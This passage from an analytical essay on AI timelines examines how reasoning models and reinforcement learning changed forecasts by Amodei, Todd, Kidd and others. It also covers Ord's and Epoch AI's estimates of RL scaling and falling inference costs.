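| March 2025 | Submission to the White House, introduction | "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029 |
| March 2025 | Submission to the White House, definition | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" |
| March 2025 | Web summary of the submission | "we expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027 |

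In the web summary, Anthropic attributed its expectation to *Machines of Loving Grace*. But the essay, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, a site of notes on AI writing, says only what could happen, and that powerful AI could take much longer. Some of the apparent increase in confidence may therefore come from loose paraphrase. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt similarly thought that some of the statements implied a probability above 50%, while others might mean only a substantial chance, perhaps above 25%.

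### Early on a new curve

Amodei made his clearest argument about reasoning models in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. The essay describes three sources of progress.

Amodei illustrated the effect of scale with a model that solves another 20% of important coding tasks for each tenfold increase in training cost. He guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold each year and said companies spend the savings on smarter models instead of cutting their budgets.

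The third source of progress is an occasional change in what developers scale up. Until 2023 they mostly scaled pretraining, and in 2024 they added RL on chains of thought. Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, so raising the amount from $0.1 million to $1 million was "enough to get huge gains". He said companies were working quickly to raise it to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. DeepSeek later reported spending $294,000 on R1's RL, which suggests that his estimate of early spending was about right.

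Going from $1 million to $100 million takes two more tenfold increases, and going to $1 billion takes three. Amodei didn't say how large the gain from each would be. If each increase helped as much as the last, developers would get two or three more such gains fairly quickly. After that, spending on RL could grow only about as fast as the whole training budget.

A temporary burst like this matters far more to someone with a short timeline. If each tenfold increase took six months, three of them would take a year and a half, at least half of the one to three years left before Amodei's date. For someone who expected powerful AI in the 2040s, the same burst would cover less than a tenth of the wait.

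Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's releases left his date unchanged, because they were roughly on the cost curve he had always taken into account. His essay treats RL as one more thing to scale, and he didn't use it as a new argument for the date. He concluded that reasoning models were cheap only for the moment, so US export controls on chips would still hold China back once the models became expensive.

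### The same hypothesis since 2017

Amodei was more explicit about this continuity in an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said he had held the same hypothesis since 2017. In his view, clever techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients, such as raw compute, plenty of varied data, long training and a goal that developers can keep scaling. Predicting text is one such goal, and earning rewards through RL is another.

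Patel objected that nobody had published a scaling law for RL like the ones for pretraining. Amodei replied that other companies had shown math contest scores rising linearly with the logarithm of training time. He said Anthropic saw the same pattern on a wide variety of RL tasks, but he gave no figures.

If Amodei remembers his 2017 views correctly, he already thought RL would probably work, so its success should hardly have changed his timeline. That fits what he wrote about DeepSeek. Reasoning models may have confirmed an expectation that he based on other evidence, so people who don't share his scaling hypothesis can't rely on his confidence. The hypothesis is also quite hard to refute, because he could keep both it and his timeline if one kind of scaling stalled and another worked.

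Amodei's hypothesis is easier to test on how far RL's benefits will spread, which he compares to the early history of pretraining. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of mostly literary text, and it did poorly on other kinds. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web and began to handle tasks it had never seen. Amodei expects the same of RL as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks, and he says this has already begun.

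Patel asked why companies were building separate training exercises for programs such as Slack if models would soon learn new skills on the job. Amodei said the aim was variety, and that developers didn't need to cover every skill. He admitted some doubt about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. His definition of powerful AI includes writing extremely good novels, so this doubt also applies to his predicted date for it.

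### Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking time

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. In a submission the next month, it cited the model and its programming tool, Claude Code, as further evidence that powerful AI would arrive soon. It pointed to greater capability and autonomy, and didn't single out longer thinking. The submission does call generating text a basic part of the reinforcement learning behind recent progress, but it does so to argue for restricting exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, which is good at generating text.

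Developers could set the maximum number of tokens Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent on thinking. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* contrasts this with o1, which offered three levels of effort, and xAI's Grok 3, which offered two. This finer control let outsiders compare results at different amounts of thinking.

According to Bind, a software company, the model's accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of thinking tokens, as o1's had. On such a curve, each doubling of tokens adds the same gain. Going from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens (two doublings) would therefore add two-fifths as much accuracy as going from 1,000 to 32,000 (five doublings), but would take about three times as many extra tokens. Anthropic warns in its documentation that Claude may not use its whole budget, especially above 32,000 tokens, so a higher limit may not produce more thinking.

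Anthropic also tested how well the model operated a computer, using the OSWorld benchmark. In Anthropic's chart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the previous version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, start with similar scores, but the newer model improves faster as each takes more steps in a single attempt.

The steeper line is more encouraging than the thinking curve, and it comes from practical computer work rather than contest mathematics. But the chart is measured in steps, and one model may have thought longer at each step, so it doesn't compare the two models at equal compute. It also doesn't separate the effect of RL from the effects of other improvements.

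### What Anthropic credited in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei gave two main reasons to expect powerful AI soon. AI had improved smoothly for a decade as developers added compute and training tasks, and it was now writing much of Anthropic's code, which sped up work on the next models. Reasoning models are part of the first reason, but he didn't present them as a turning point. He complained that public opinion swings every few months between fear that AI has hit a wall and excitement about a breakthrough, while AI keeps improving steadily.

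In January 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away. In October 2024 he had named 2026 as the earliest date, so his earliest date had moved later by roughly a year. He told Patel that he had a 50/50 hunch that powerful AI would arrive in one to three years, between early 2027 and early 2029, and that he was 90% confident it would arrive within ten years. He also said that progress had gone roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two.

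As evidence of progress, Amodei cited METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take humans about four hours with 50% reliability. Two working weeks is 20 times as long, so reaching it would take 4.3 doublings. That is about 17 months if task length doubles every four months, and two and a half years if it doubles every seven. At the faster rate, models would reach two-week tasks in 2027, but still with 50% reliability, and a smart employee would fail at far fewer than half of such tasks.

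In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic similarly projected that, if the trend continued, AI systems could at some point in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. This would meet one part of the definition of powerful AI, around the time Anthropic had once expected AI to meet all of it.

In 2026 Anthropic was putting more emphasis on AI's help with the company's own research. It reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, "is starting to happen across the industry".

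The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research, as Amodei acknowledged to Patel when he called it a very weak criterion. He estimated in early 2026 that coding models sped up Anthropic's work by 15% to 20% overall, compared with about 5% six months earlier. In the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, the technical report that accompanied the model in September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its research pace that it could attribute to AI.

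That finding is compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as a year earlier, with AI responsible for 80% of the speed-up. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8, which is a large effect but short of a doubling. That increase would be at least four times the speed-up Amodei estimated early in the year, if the two figures measure roughly the same thing.

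Reasoning training may have contributed indirectly to this speed-up, since Amodei says developers extended RL from mathematics to code. But Anthropic's later case for a short timeline depends on whether coding models speed up research, and pretraining, RL or better tools could all have improved those models.

### Greenblatt's alternative

In November 2025, Greenblatt was sceptical of the early-2027 prediction. He worked out what intermediate progress AI would have to make for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027, so that people could check the prediction during 2026 instead of waiting for the deadline. He thought the required pace was probably too fast, and expected the prediction to be clearly falsified by mid-2027.

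He thought that by early 2027, AI might roughly double the speed of research engineering at leading companies. By then, he also expected it to succeed more often than not at tasks that would take one of their skilled engineers a full working day, if that engineer didn't already know much about the specific task.

Progress since then seems to have been somewhat faster than Greenblatt expected. Daniel Kokotajlo put the speed-up for engineers at AI companies at twofold by August 2026, about half a year earlier than Greenblatt had expected. But companies would still need those engineers, so Greenblatt may have been too cautious about 2026 and still be right that powerful AI won't arrive by early 2027.

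### Inside knowledge and commercial interest

Amodei sees unreleased models, internal scaling curves and spending plans that outsiders don't. This knowledge was most useful for his claims about RL in January 2025, when he knew that Anthropic was spending little on it and planned to spend more. It's less useful for judging whether skills learned on checkable problems will make a model a better scientist than a Nobel Prize winner, since no company has yet trained such a model.

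Anthropic also has a lot to gain when people believe its forecast. A short timeline makes the company more attractive to investors. In the March 2025 submission, Anthropic used the forecast to argue for tighter export controls, which would hinder competitors such as DeepSeek, and for the government to buy more AI. These interests don't make the forecast wrong, and Amodei and his co-founders believed in rapid scaling before they had a company to finance. In 2023 Anthropic acknowledged that its work on AI might bias its view.

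Outsiders can check Amodei's earlier predictions. In 2023 he told Patel to expect systems within three years that would be hard to distinguish from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel later agreed that this had come true, but he had assumed such systems would also automate much of white-collar work, and they hadn't.

In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He told Patel that this had happened at Anthropic and some other places. Anthropic later gave a figure of over 80% for May 2026, which is somewhat at odds with his claim, although the two figures may count code differently. His predictions have been more accurate about what models can do in tests and conversations than about how those abilities affect ordinary work.

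Patel also asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if it expected a country of geniuses so soon. Amodei answered that data centres take a year or two to build, so a company has to commit the money early. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If Anthropic bought enough computing power for that much revenue and the growth came a year late, it would go bankrupt.

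He was fairly confident about the technology but thought the revenue might follow one, two or even five years later, which is a coherent reason to spend cautiously. But a company that privately doubted its own forecast date would also spend cautiously, so we can't tell from Anthropic's restraint how firmly it believes the forecast.

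## Plans and arguments that drew other conclusions

Anthropic committed itself to a date, while Google DeepMind's safety plan requires only that AGI might come soon. In that plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) find AGI plausible by 2030 but say they are highly uncertain. They define AGI as a system at least as capable as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

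### Google DeepMind's plan for any date

Shah and colleagues call their approach "anytime" because it focuses on safety measures that a developer could quickly add to its current training methods. They leave out slower research, such as applying formal mathematical methods to AI. That research would deserve more attention if AGI were clearly decades away. But smaller changes in the forecast would hardly affect their advice, since a company should prepare whether the chance of AGI by 2030 is 15% or 40%.

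Shah and colleagues draw their evidence on timelines mostly from forecasts older than o1. In 2020, Cotra's biological anchors forecast gave a median of 2052 for transformative AI, which she moved to 2040 two years later. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform workers at every task by 2060. In a survey a year later, that date was 2047. Shah and colleagues also warn that forecasters have a poor record. In a database of 95 predictions about AI, the experts' predictions contradicted each other and looked no different from those of non-experts.

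Elsewhere in the paper, Shah and colleagues treat reasoning models as a continuation of existing methods. They describe the current paradigm as more compute and data, better algorithms, and the use of learning and search to turn these into abilities. AlphaGo already combined learning with search, so o1 fits easily into this paradigm. They cite Jones's Hex experiments as evidence that extra search brings predictable gains, and describe reasoning models as chatbots with somewhat higher capabilities. For progress to 2030, they estimate growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency but give no figure for inference.

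o1 fits less comfortably with another of their assumptions, that general abilities won't jump suddenly when compute, data and research effort grow gradually. They report that most sudden gains on single tasks have been no larger than 50 percentage points. o1 beat GPT-4o by 65 points on the AIME mathematics exam. They do allow for large jumps in narrow skills, and o1 improved much less on some other tests. They also think a new training technique could bring a discontinuous improvement, but consider this unlikely.

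Shah and colleagues doubt that models can yet learn substantially new concepts by thinking longer. They suspect this would require a new architecture, because developers gave up some capacity for step-by-step reasoning in today's models to make pretraining efficient. They cite ARC-AGI as a test of this skill, although OpenAI's o3 preview had already done well on the original version.

### A strategy for governments

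Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that no country could safely try to build superintelligence alone, because its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also want governments to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and to manufacture more chips at home.

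Their executive summary gives no date for superintelligence and doesn't mention reasoning models. They believe the threat of sabotage already exists, so their advice about it doesn't depend on a forecast. But chip factories take years to build, so they would help less if superintelligence were only two years away.

The speed of progress near the end matters more to Hendrycks and colleagues' argument. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each 100 times as fast as a person. Even if the copies sped up AI development only tenfold overall, a decade of progress would take a year. As in Aschenbrenner's forecast, the same chips could run far fewer copies if each had to think for a long time. Rivals would then have longer to notice the project, and access to chips would matter even more than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest.

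### Altman's confidence

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim for superintelligence. Two months earlier he had said, more cautiously, that he could see a path for the progress of the past three years to continue for another three, six or nine years.

Altman's well-known passage contains no date and no reason for his new confidence, but other people connected that confidence with reasoning models. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, pointed out that Altman's tone changed just as OpenAI announced o3. Gwern suggested, in a comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, that OpenAI's staff had watched the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 and expected a model one or two generations later to automate AI research. Both explanations are plausible,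 but they are guesses about Altman's thinking.

### Todd's four drivers

Todd made a much fuller case in March 2025. He argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility because four sources of progress, including RL for reasoning and longer thinking, could all continue until at least 2028.

| Driver | Position in early 2025 | Todd's projection for 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining runs | Effective compute growing 12-fold a year | 300,000 times GPT-4's effective compute |
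| RL for reasoning | o1, o3 and R1 | Perhaps 40,000 times more effective compute for RL |
| Longer thinking | About an hour's worth of human thought | 100,000 times longer on valuable tasks |
| Agents with memory and tools | Tasks of up to about an hour | Perhaps tasks of several weeks |

He considered RL especially important because it had begun to work while many people thought AI was stalling. If pretraining ran short of text, models could generate their own training material by solving problems and keeping the correct solutions. He also expected at least one more driver to appear by 2028, since new ones had been arriving every year or two.

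The figure of 40,000 is at the optimistic end of the range his assumptions allow. He supposes that companies could spend 100 to 1,000 times more on RL than OpenAI spent on o1, using chips four times as efficient and algorithms 100 times as efficient. But their models might have 10 to 100 times as many parameters, which would make each attempt require more compute. Together, these assumptions give a 400-fold to 40,000-fold increase.

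Todd expected that by 2026 a customer could pay 100,000 times the normal price for performance that would otherwise arrive in 2028. He relied on Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate that letting a model think 100,000 times longer can replace about a 1,000-fold increase in training. At the growth rate he assumed, that equals nearly three years of progress. But the estimate applies to code and formal proofs. For most language tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson found a tenfold saving, which would equal less than a year of progress.

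His four drivers also depend on each other. Models need RL to make good use of longer thinking, and agents need reliable reasoning because mistakes add up over a long task. Better reasoning could therefore greatly improve agents, but if RL stopped helping, three of the four drivers would probably all contribute less than expected.

### Before 2030 or much later

Like Aschenbrenner, Todd thinks AGI will probably arrive either soon or considerably later. A training run ten times larger than those he expects in 2028 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and one ten times larger again would cost trillions. Even if sales of AI chips stayed at their current level, the chips would use over 4% of US electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need about 40%. The number of researchers can't keep growing at its recent pace either. He therefore expects progress to slow between 2028 and 2032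 unless revenue from AI can fund its development or AI can do much of the research.

He may exaggerate how sharply AI progress would slow. He writes that if growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency fell from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, an improvement like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of 2.5. But those growth rates imply about seven years. That would still be a major slowdown, but it would leave a good chance of AGI in the 2030s.

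Todd gives roughly even odds that AI will have transformative effects by around 2030, though his estimate varies between 30% and 80% from day to day. He is more confident that a probability of AGI below 10% is too low.

He also gives what he considers the strongest argument against his view. RL needs answers that someone can check quickly, but many jobs are largely about deciding what to do, coordinating with colleagues and working on long projects with unclear goals. AI could become superhuman at well-defined tasks but remain a tool for everything else. If programmers spend half their time coding and AI makes that half ten times faster, they finish their work only about 1.8 times as fast. AI companies might then earn too little to pay for larger training runs, and progress would slow after about 2028.

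Todd mainly replies that METR's time horizon keeps growing, and that longer tasks require more planning and understanding of context. He also suggests that models can break long tasks into short ones. He extrapolated to a six-hour horizon by the end of 2026, which looks cautious because METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at more than four hours by January of that year.

But METR built its original tasks so that a computer could score them, and the objection is about work that a computer can't score. Breaking up a long task helps only if the model chooses sensible parts and can tell whether it has done each one properly. Todd's reply therefore supports rapid progress in software better than it supports AGI. He recognises the difficulty and calls agents the most uncertain of the four drivers.

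### Perhaps a year closer

In *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (January 2025), Ryan Kidd drew a much smaller conclusion from the same models. He judged that AGI timelines were largely unchanged but might be a year closer. He based this on the one-year drop in the Metaculus and Manifold forecasts, and said he had no better view. His estimate is therefore a useful summary of those forecasts, but not a separate reason to believe them.

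Kidd thought reasoning models would change safety work more than AGI's arrival date. A developer might reach AGI with a smaller model that uses more computing power at inference, and thieves could copy its weights more easily. But a terrorist group that stole such a model would struggle to pay for enough computing power to use it well. He also expected export controls to need revision, because some chips are better suited to inference than to training.

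### Expensive thinking and a slower takeoff

In AI forecasting, takeoff means the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Soon after o1-preview appeared, one writer argued that reliance on long chains of thought would make takeoff slower and safer. A slower takeoff is more gradual, but it can still begin earlier than a sudden one.

One argument is that a developer could preview its next model by giving the current one 100 times as much thinking time. If the current model couldn't design a biological weapon even then, the next one probably couldn't with the usual thinking time. Dangerous abilities would first appear in a familiar model and be expensive to use, which would give people time to prepare.

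Giving the current model more thinking would probably show only part of the next model's improvement. If the next model had 100 times the training compute, 100 times as much thinking would match only about 46 times as much training at Jones's exchange rate, or 21 times at Ord's. It would show even less where extra thinking stops helping early. One critic pointed out that no amount of thinking would let GPT-2 solve AIME problems.

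Another critic observed that a model can do a lot of thinking in little time. A model that writes 100 tokens a second, day and night, produces about 300 times as many as a person who thinks at one token a second for eight hours a day, so it could match a month of human thought in under three hours. Long thinking would therefore slow takeoff mainly by limiting how many copies of the model a company could run.

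A simple economic model that Shah and colleagues discuss helps to show how much this limit matters. Suppose AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of chips $c$, and let $A$ be the efficiency of its software. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta+1}$$

Here $\theta$ is a constant, $\lambda$ measures how much progress speeds up when research effort increases, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating if $\lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1. Researchers have estimated this ratio at 0.83 for computer chess. Their median estimates for several other kinds of software were above 1, but the data were too limited to rule out values below 1.

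If every AI researcher needs $k$ times as much compute, the company can run only as many as it could with $c/k$ chips. Everything then takes $k^{\lambda}$ times as long. With $k = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, changes that would have taken one year take ten. But $k$ has no effect on the exponent of $A$, so expensive thinking delays an accelerating takeoff without preventing it. (The model also ignores the compute that experiments need, which would slow progress further.)

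The delay could end quickly if long thinking led to a much more efficient method. In this example, a discovery that cut the cost of reasoning a hundredfold would remove the delay. The slower-takeoff argument is therefore more convincing for the first expensive systems than for the period after they start improving AI.

### How authors used the new models

| Author or argument | Timeline premise | Role of reasoning models | Reading |
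|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | AGI plausible by 2027 | He expected longer thinking before o1 appeared | Part of the original forecast |
| *AI 2027* authors | Story set in 2027, with later median forecasts | Faster progress since 2024 helped set their growth rate | Confirmation |
| Amodei | Powerful AI most likely in 2026–2027, as of January 2025 | RL was one more thing to scale | Continuity |
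| Shah and colleagues | AGI plausible by 2030 | An extension of learning and search | Continuity |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No date in their summary | None in their summary | Irrelevant to the central argument |
| Altman | No date in his January 2025 statement | Other people made the connection | Unclear |
| Todd | Roughly even odds of transformative AI by around 2030 | Two of four drivers | Confirmation |
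| Kidd | Forecasting sites' dates of 2029 and 2031 | Might bring AGI a year closer | Mostly continuity |
| Slower-takeoff argument | None | New abilities arrive gradually and at a high price | Changes the speed of takeoff more than its date |

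## How much of the gain came from longer thinking, and whether it can be repeated

Todd and Amodei both expected more RL to bring further large gains. Toby Ord has made the most detailed case that such gains will soon become too expensive. He separates the part of the first reasoning models' improvement that came from a better model from the part that came from longer thinking, and estimates what it would cost to get the same improvement again.

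### Dividing up the first gain

Ord compared two Anthropic models, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He assumed that Anthropic made the newer model by using RL to train the older one to reason. He plotted the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a line through the points to find the score it would have got with answers as short as the older model's. He attributed any improvement at that length to RL making the model better, and the rest to longer thinking. If Anthropic also improved the base model in between, RL contributed even less than this method implies.

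| Test | Points gained at equal length | Points gained from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest problems | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, longer thinking used up to 30 times as many tokens. Epoch AI had earlier credited RL with about half of the gain, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than the older model even with its thinking mode off. But its answers in that mode were about twice as long as the older model's, so part of that improvement came from longer reasoning.

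Ord's 82% is the share of the gain that somebody has to pay for at every use. RL was responsible for more than the other 18%, because the older model couldn't have made good use of 30 times as many tokens. Without RL, most of the 28 points wouldn't exist either.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) studies the same issue in dollars. It combines benchmark results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate how fast scores rose at a fixed cost of running the test. Holding cost fixed roughly halved the rate of progress on GPQA, but made little difference on AIME and SWE-bench Verified, where the best models improved 14% and 12% faster than the cost-adjusted trend.

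This seems to conflict with Ord's table, where AIME performance depends most on longer thinking. That is probably because Ord compared models released four months apart, while Gundlach and colleagues followed the market for a year and a half. They found that $0.10 bought about the same AIME performance as $1.00 had three months earlier. Longer thinking may have produced the first jump in mathematics performance, with cheaper models matching it soon afterwards.

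### Ten thousand times more RL

A developer can seek another gain by increasing thinking time again or by training the model with more RL. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the two using the chart OpenAI published with o1.

1. With 100 times more thinking, o1's AIME accuracy rose from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per OOM.
2. With 100 times more RL, it rose from about 33% to 66%, or roughly 16 points per OOM.
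3. The slope for RL is about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many OOMs. Doubling the OOMs means squaring the factor, and 100 squared is 10,000.

The scores are rough readings from a chart. Taken literally, they give 3.6 orders of magnitude, or about 4,000 times more RL, which Ord rounds up to 10,000. OpenAI's later chart for o1 and o3 fits the higher figure better, since accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

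Ord's rule also implies that ten times more RL raises scores about as much as three times more thinking. OpenAI's charts fit this: o1 needed roughly three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and o3 needed about three times as many as GPT-5. But the GPT-5 comparison supports the rule only weakly, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much RL it used for GPT-5 or what else it improved.

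At Ord's exchange rate between thinking and pretraining, matching one GPT generation, or a hundredfold increase in pretraining, takes 1,000 times more thinking. The RL needed grows with the square of the increase in thinking, so another jump of that size would take about a million times more RL.

The million is much less certain than the 10,000, because squaring the exchange rate magnifies any error in it. Jones's rate from Hex gives 225 instead of 1,000, and 225 squared is about 50,000. Ord's conclusion still holds, because no company could afford either increase once RL is a large part of its budget, but the million is only a rough estimate.

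Ord thinks RL scales poorly because a model gets little information from one right-or-wrong result at the end of a long answer. He estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

### When more RL stops being cheap

Let $r$ be the compute spent on RL divided by the compute spent on pretraining. Ten times more RL then multiplies total training compute by

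$$\frac{1+10r}{1+r}$$

The table shows this multiple at different starting points, with pretraining costing 1 unit. The last column extends Ord's argument. If ten times more RL lets users get the same results with about a third of the thinking, it saves around 68% of the inference bill. The column gives the lifetime inference bill at which that saving covers the cost of the extra training.

| RL before the increase | Total before | Total after | Multiple | Inference bill that would justify it |
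|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 | 13 |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 | 130 |

When RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total training cost by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. According to Ord, leading companies already spend more on running their models than on training them, so a company with a very popular model might still choose to make that increase. Another tenfold increase after that would make sense only if the company's inference bill were 130 times the cost of pretraining.

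xAI may have reached equality in July 2025. At the launch of Grok 4, it showed a chart in which the bars for RL and pretraining compute were about the same size. xAI trained the model on 200,000 chips. Ord calculates that a millionfold increase from there would mean replacing each chip with five data centres as large as xAI's, and running them on five years' worth of the world's electricity.

In November 2025 Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were spending almost as much on RL as on pre-training. He estimated that the industry had scaled up RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. By his conversion, this had delivered roughly one GPT generation's worth of improvement at a very low price. He allowed that another 10 or 100 times more RL might bring "another jump or two" in reasoning.

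In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI forecast that growth in RL compute would slow within about a year. He knew of two models, R1 and one from Nvidia, whose RL had used more than 10²³ FLOP, while the largest training runs used over 10²⁶. That left room for RL compute to grow by about three orders of magnitude, and he assumed developers would add one every three to five months.

His forecast used the early estimate for R1, which DeepSeek's later data reduced to around 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. From that lower figure, the gap is 4.2 orders of magnitude, which would take 13 to 21 months to close at the same pace, ending between February and October 2026. However, if xAI's chart is accurate, one company closed the gap only two months after You's forecast. He also noted that reasoning models might keep improving quickly after RL slowed, if better data and algorithms had caused most of their progress.

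### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's account. It agrees that longer thinking is often more efficient than more RL for problems a model can solve that way, and that models need long outputs to benefit from RL. But it points out that RL also lets models do some tasks, including many of METR's, that they couldn't have done before however long they thought.

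Its first objection is that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 chart, the panels contain few points, and outsiders don't know the details that could affect the slopes. Ord's working paper partly answers the complaint about the axes by reproducing a later version of the chart, on which OpenAI labelled the relative amounts of compute. These labels confirm that both panels cover a hundredfold range, but they don't add any points, and both charts still come from one company and one mathematics exam.

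Epoch AI also argues that RL has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a tiny part of the budget. Epoch AI cites research in which a newer RL method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. Those experiments used far less compute than o1, so the result might not hold at larger scales.

If it did, RL would scale about as well as thinking time. The 10,000-fold increase would shrink to a hundredfold, and the millionfold increase to a thousandfold. Even so, a developer that already used as much compute for RL as for pretraining would need to multiply its training compute by 500 to get a GPT-sized jump. Better algorithms could make the next one or two increases much more useful, but they would have to keep improving to replace a whole generation of pretraining.

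Much of the work on RL since o3 has gone into new subjects. AIME accuracy doesn't measure progress in those subjects, so Ord's estimate may understate what companies have gained from RL. His estimate may also overstate how easily those gains will continue, if each new subject needs its own supply of problems and reliable ways to check answers.

### The falling cost of a given result

Epoch AI's other main objection is that the high price of long thinking at launch is temporary, because the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

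Its example is a score of about 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed around 43 million output tokens to reach it on a high reasoning setting. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million on a low setting. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of fivefold per year.

Distillation, more concise reasoning, and better software and chips all contribute to the fall. Epoch AI acknowledges that distilled models can be brittle and tend to do particularly well on benchmarks. Models below a certain size may also be unable to work as good general agents, however well developers train them.

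ARC-AGI-1 is a more dramatic example. In 2026 ARC Prize verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per puzzle. The high setting of o3-preview had cost thousands of times more, but its extra attempts had added so little that the low setting, at about $26 per puzzle, is a fairer comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored much higher than o3-preview did at that setting, for a fiftieth of the price.

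Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of reaching a given score on GPQA or AIME fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and stronger competition, they attributed about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms. The pace ranged from a factor of 1.7 a year for the lowest range of GPQA scores to 31 for the highest. For SWE-bench Verified, the test closest to paid work, they had too little data to establish that the price had fallen at all.

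They found the opposite trend for the best available performance, with the cost of running whichever model held the record rising 3 to 18 times a year. Both trends can hold at once. If thinking becomes ten times cheaper but the next record takes a hundred times more of it, that record costs ten times as much as the previous one.

Long thinking therefore delays affordable AI more than it delays the first demonstration. Suppose the first system able to do a researcher's job costs a thousand times too much. With costs falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, it would become affordable in three to four years, compared with five at Ord's earlier fourfold rate. An AI company that badly wanted the extra research might pay the higher price sooner.

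### Tokens and completed tasks

Evidence from 2026 makes the rate of decline less certain. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index from 21,024 posted prices and adjusted it for the models' benchmark performance. The adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. All of the fall came from companies selling better models at similar prices, and half of it happened in two months. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

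The 40% fall is much slower than the fivefold one, but Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, while Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues measure the lowest price of reaching a given score. A buyer who switches every few months to the cheapest model that meets their needs sees prices fall faster than the average.

The price per token can also mislead, because a reasoning model may use many more tokens for the same job. Zhu therefore tried to estimate the price of a completed task, but withdrew the paper's original result because the data couldn't support it. In the revised version, one estimate has the logarithm of that price rising by 0.31 a year, with a range from −0.61 to 1.45. The main problem is that Zhu had each model's token use only for the summer of 2026 and had to apply it to every earlier month.

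Zhu also reports a much more favourable estimate by Emberson and Roodman (2026), that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. They used the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token limit for each level. Epoch AI repeated the figure in September 2026. The two results don't contradict each other, because Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier. There is good evidence that costs have fallen rapidly for people who can choose the cheapest model for a benchmark-like task, but nobody has yet shown how fast the price of ordinary finished work is falling.

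### Larger tasks and higher relative costs

AI can cost more per task without becoming more expensive relative to human labor. Ryan Greenblatt points out that newer models use more compute partly because they attempt larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. He reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from spending more relative to the cost of a person. Some invented prices illustrate the difference, assuming a person is paid $100 an hour.

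| Case | Task length for a person | Human cost | AI cost | AI cost as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 1 hour | $100 | $3 | 3% |
| Better model | 8 hours | $800 | $24 | 3% |
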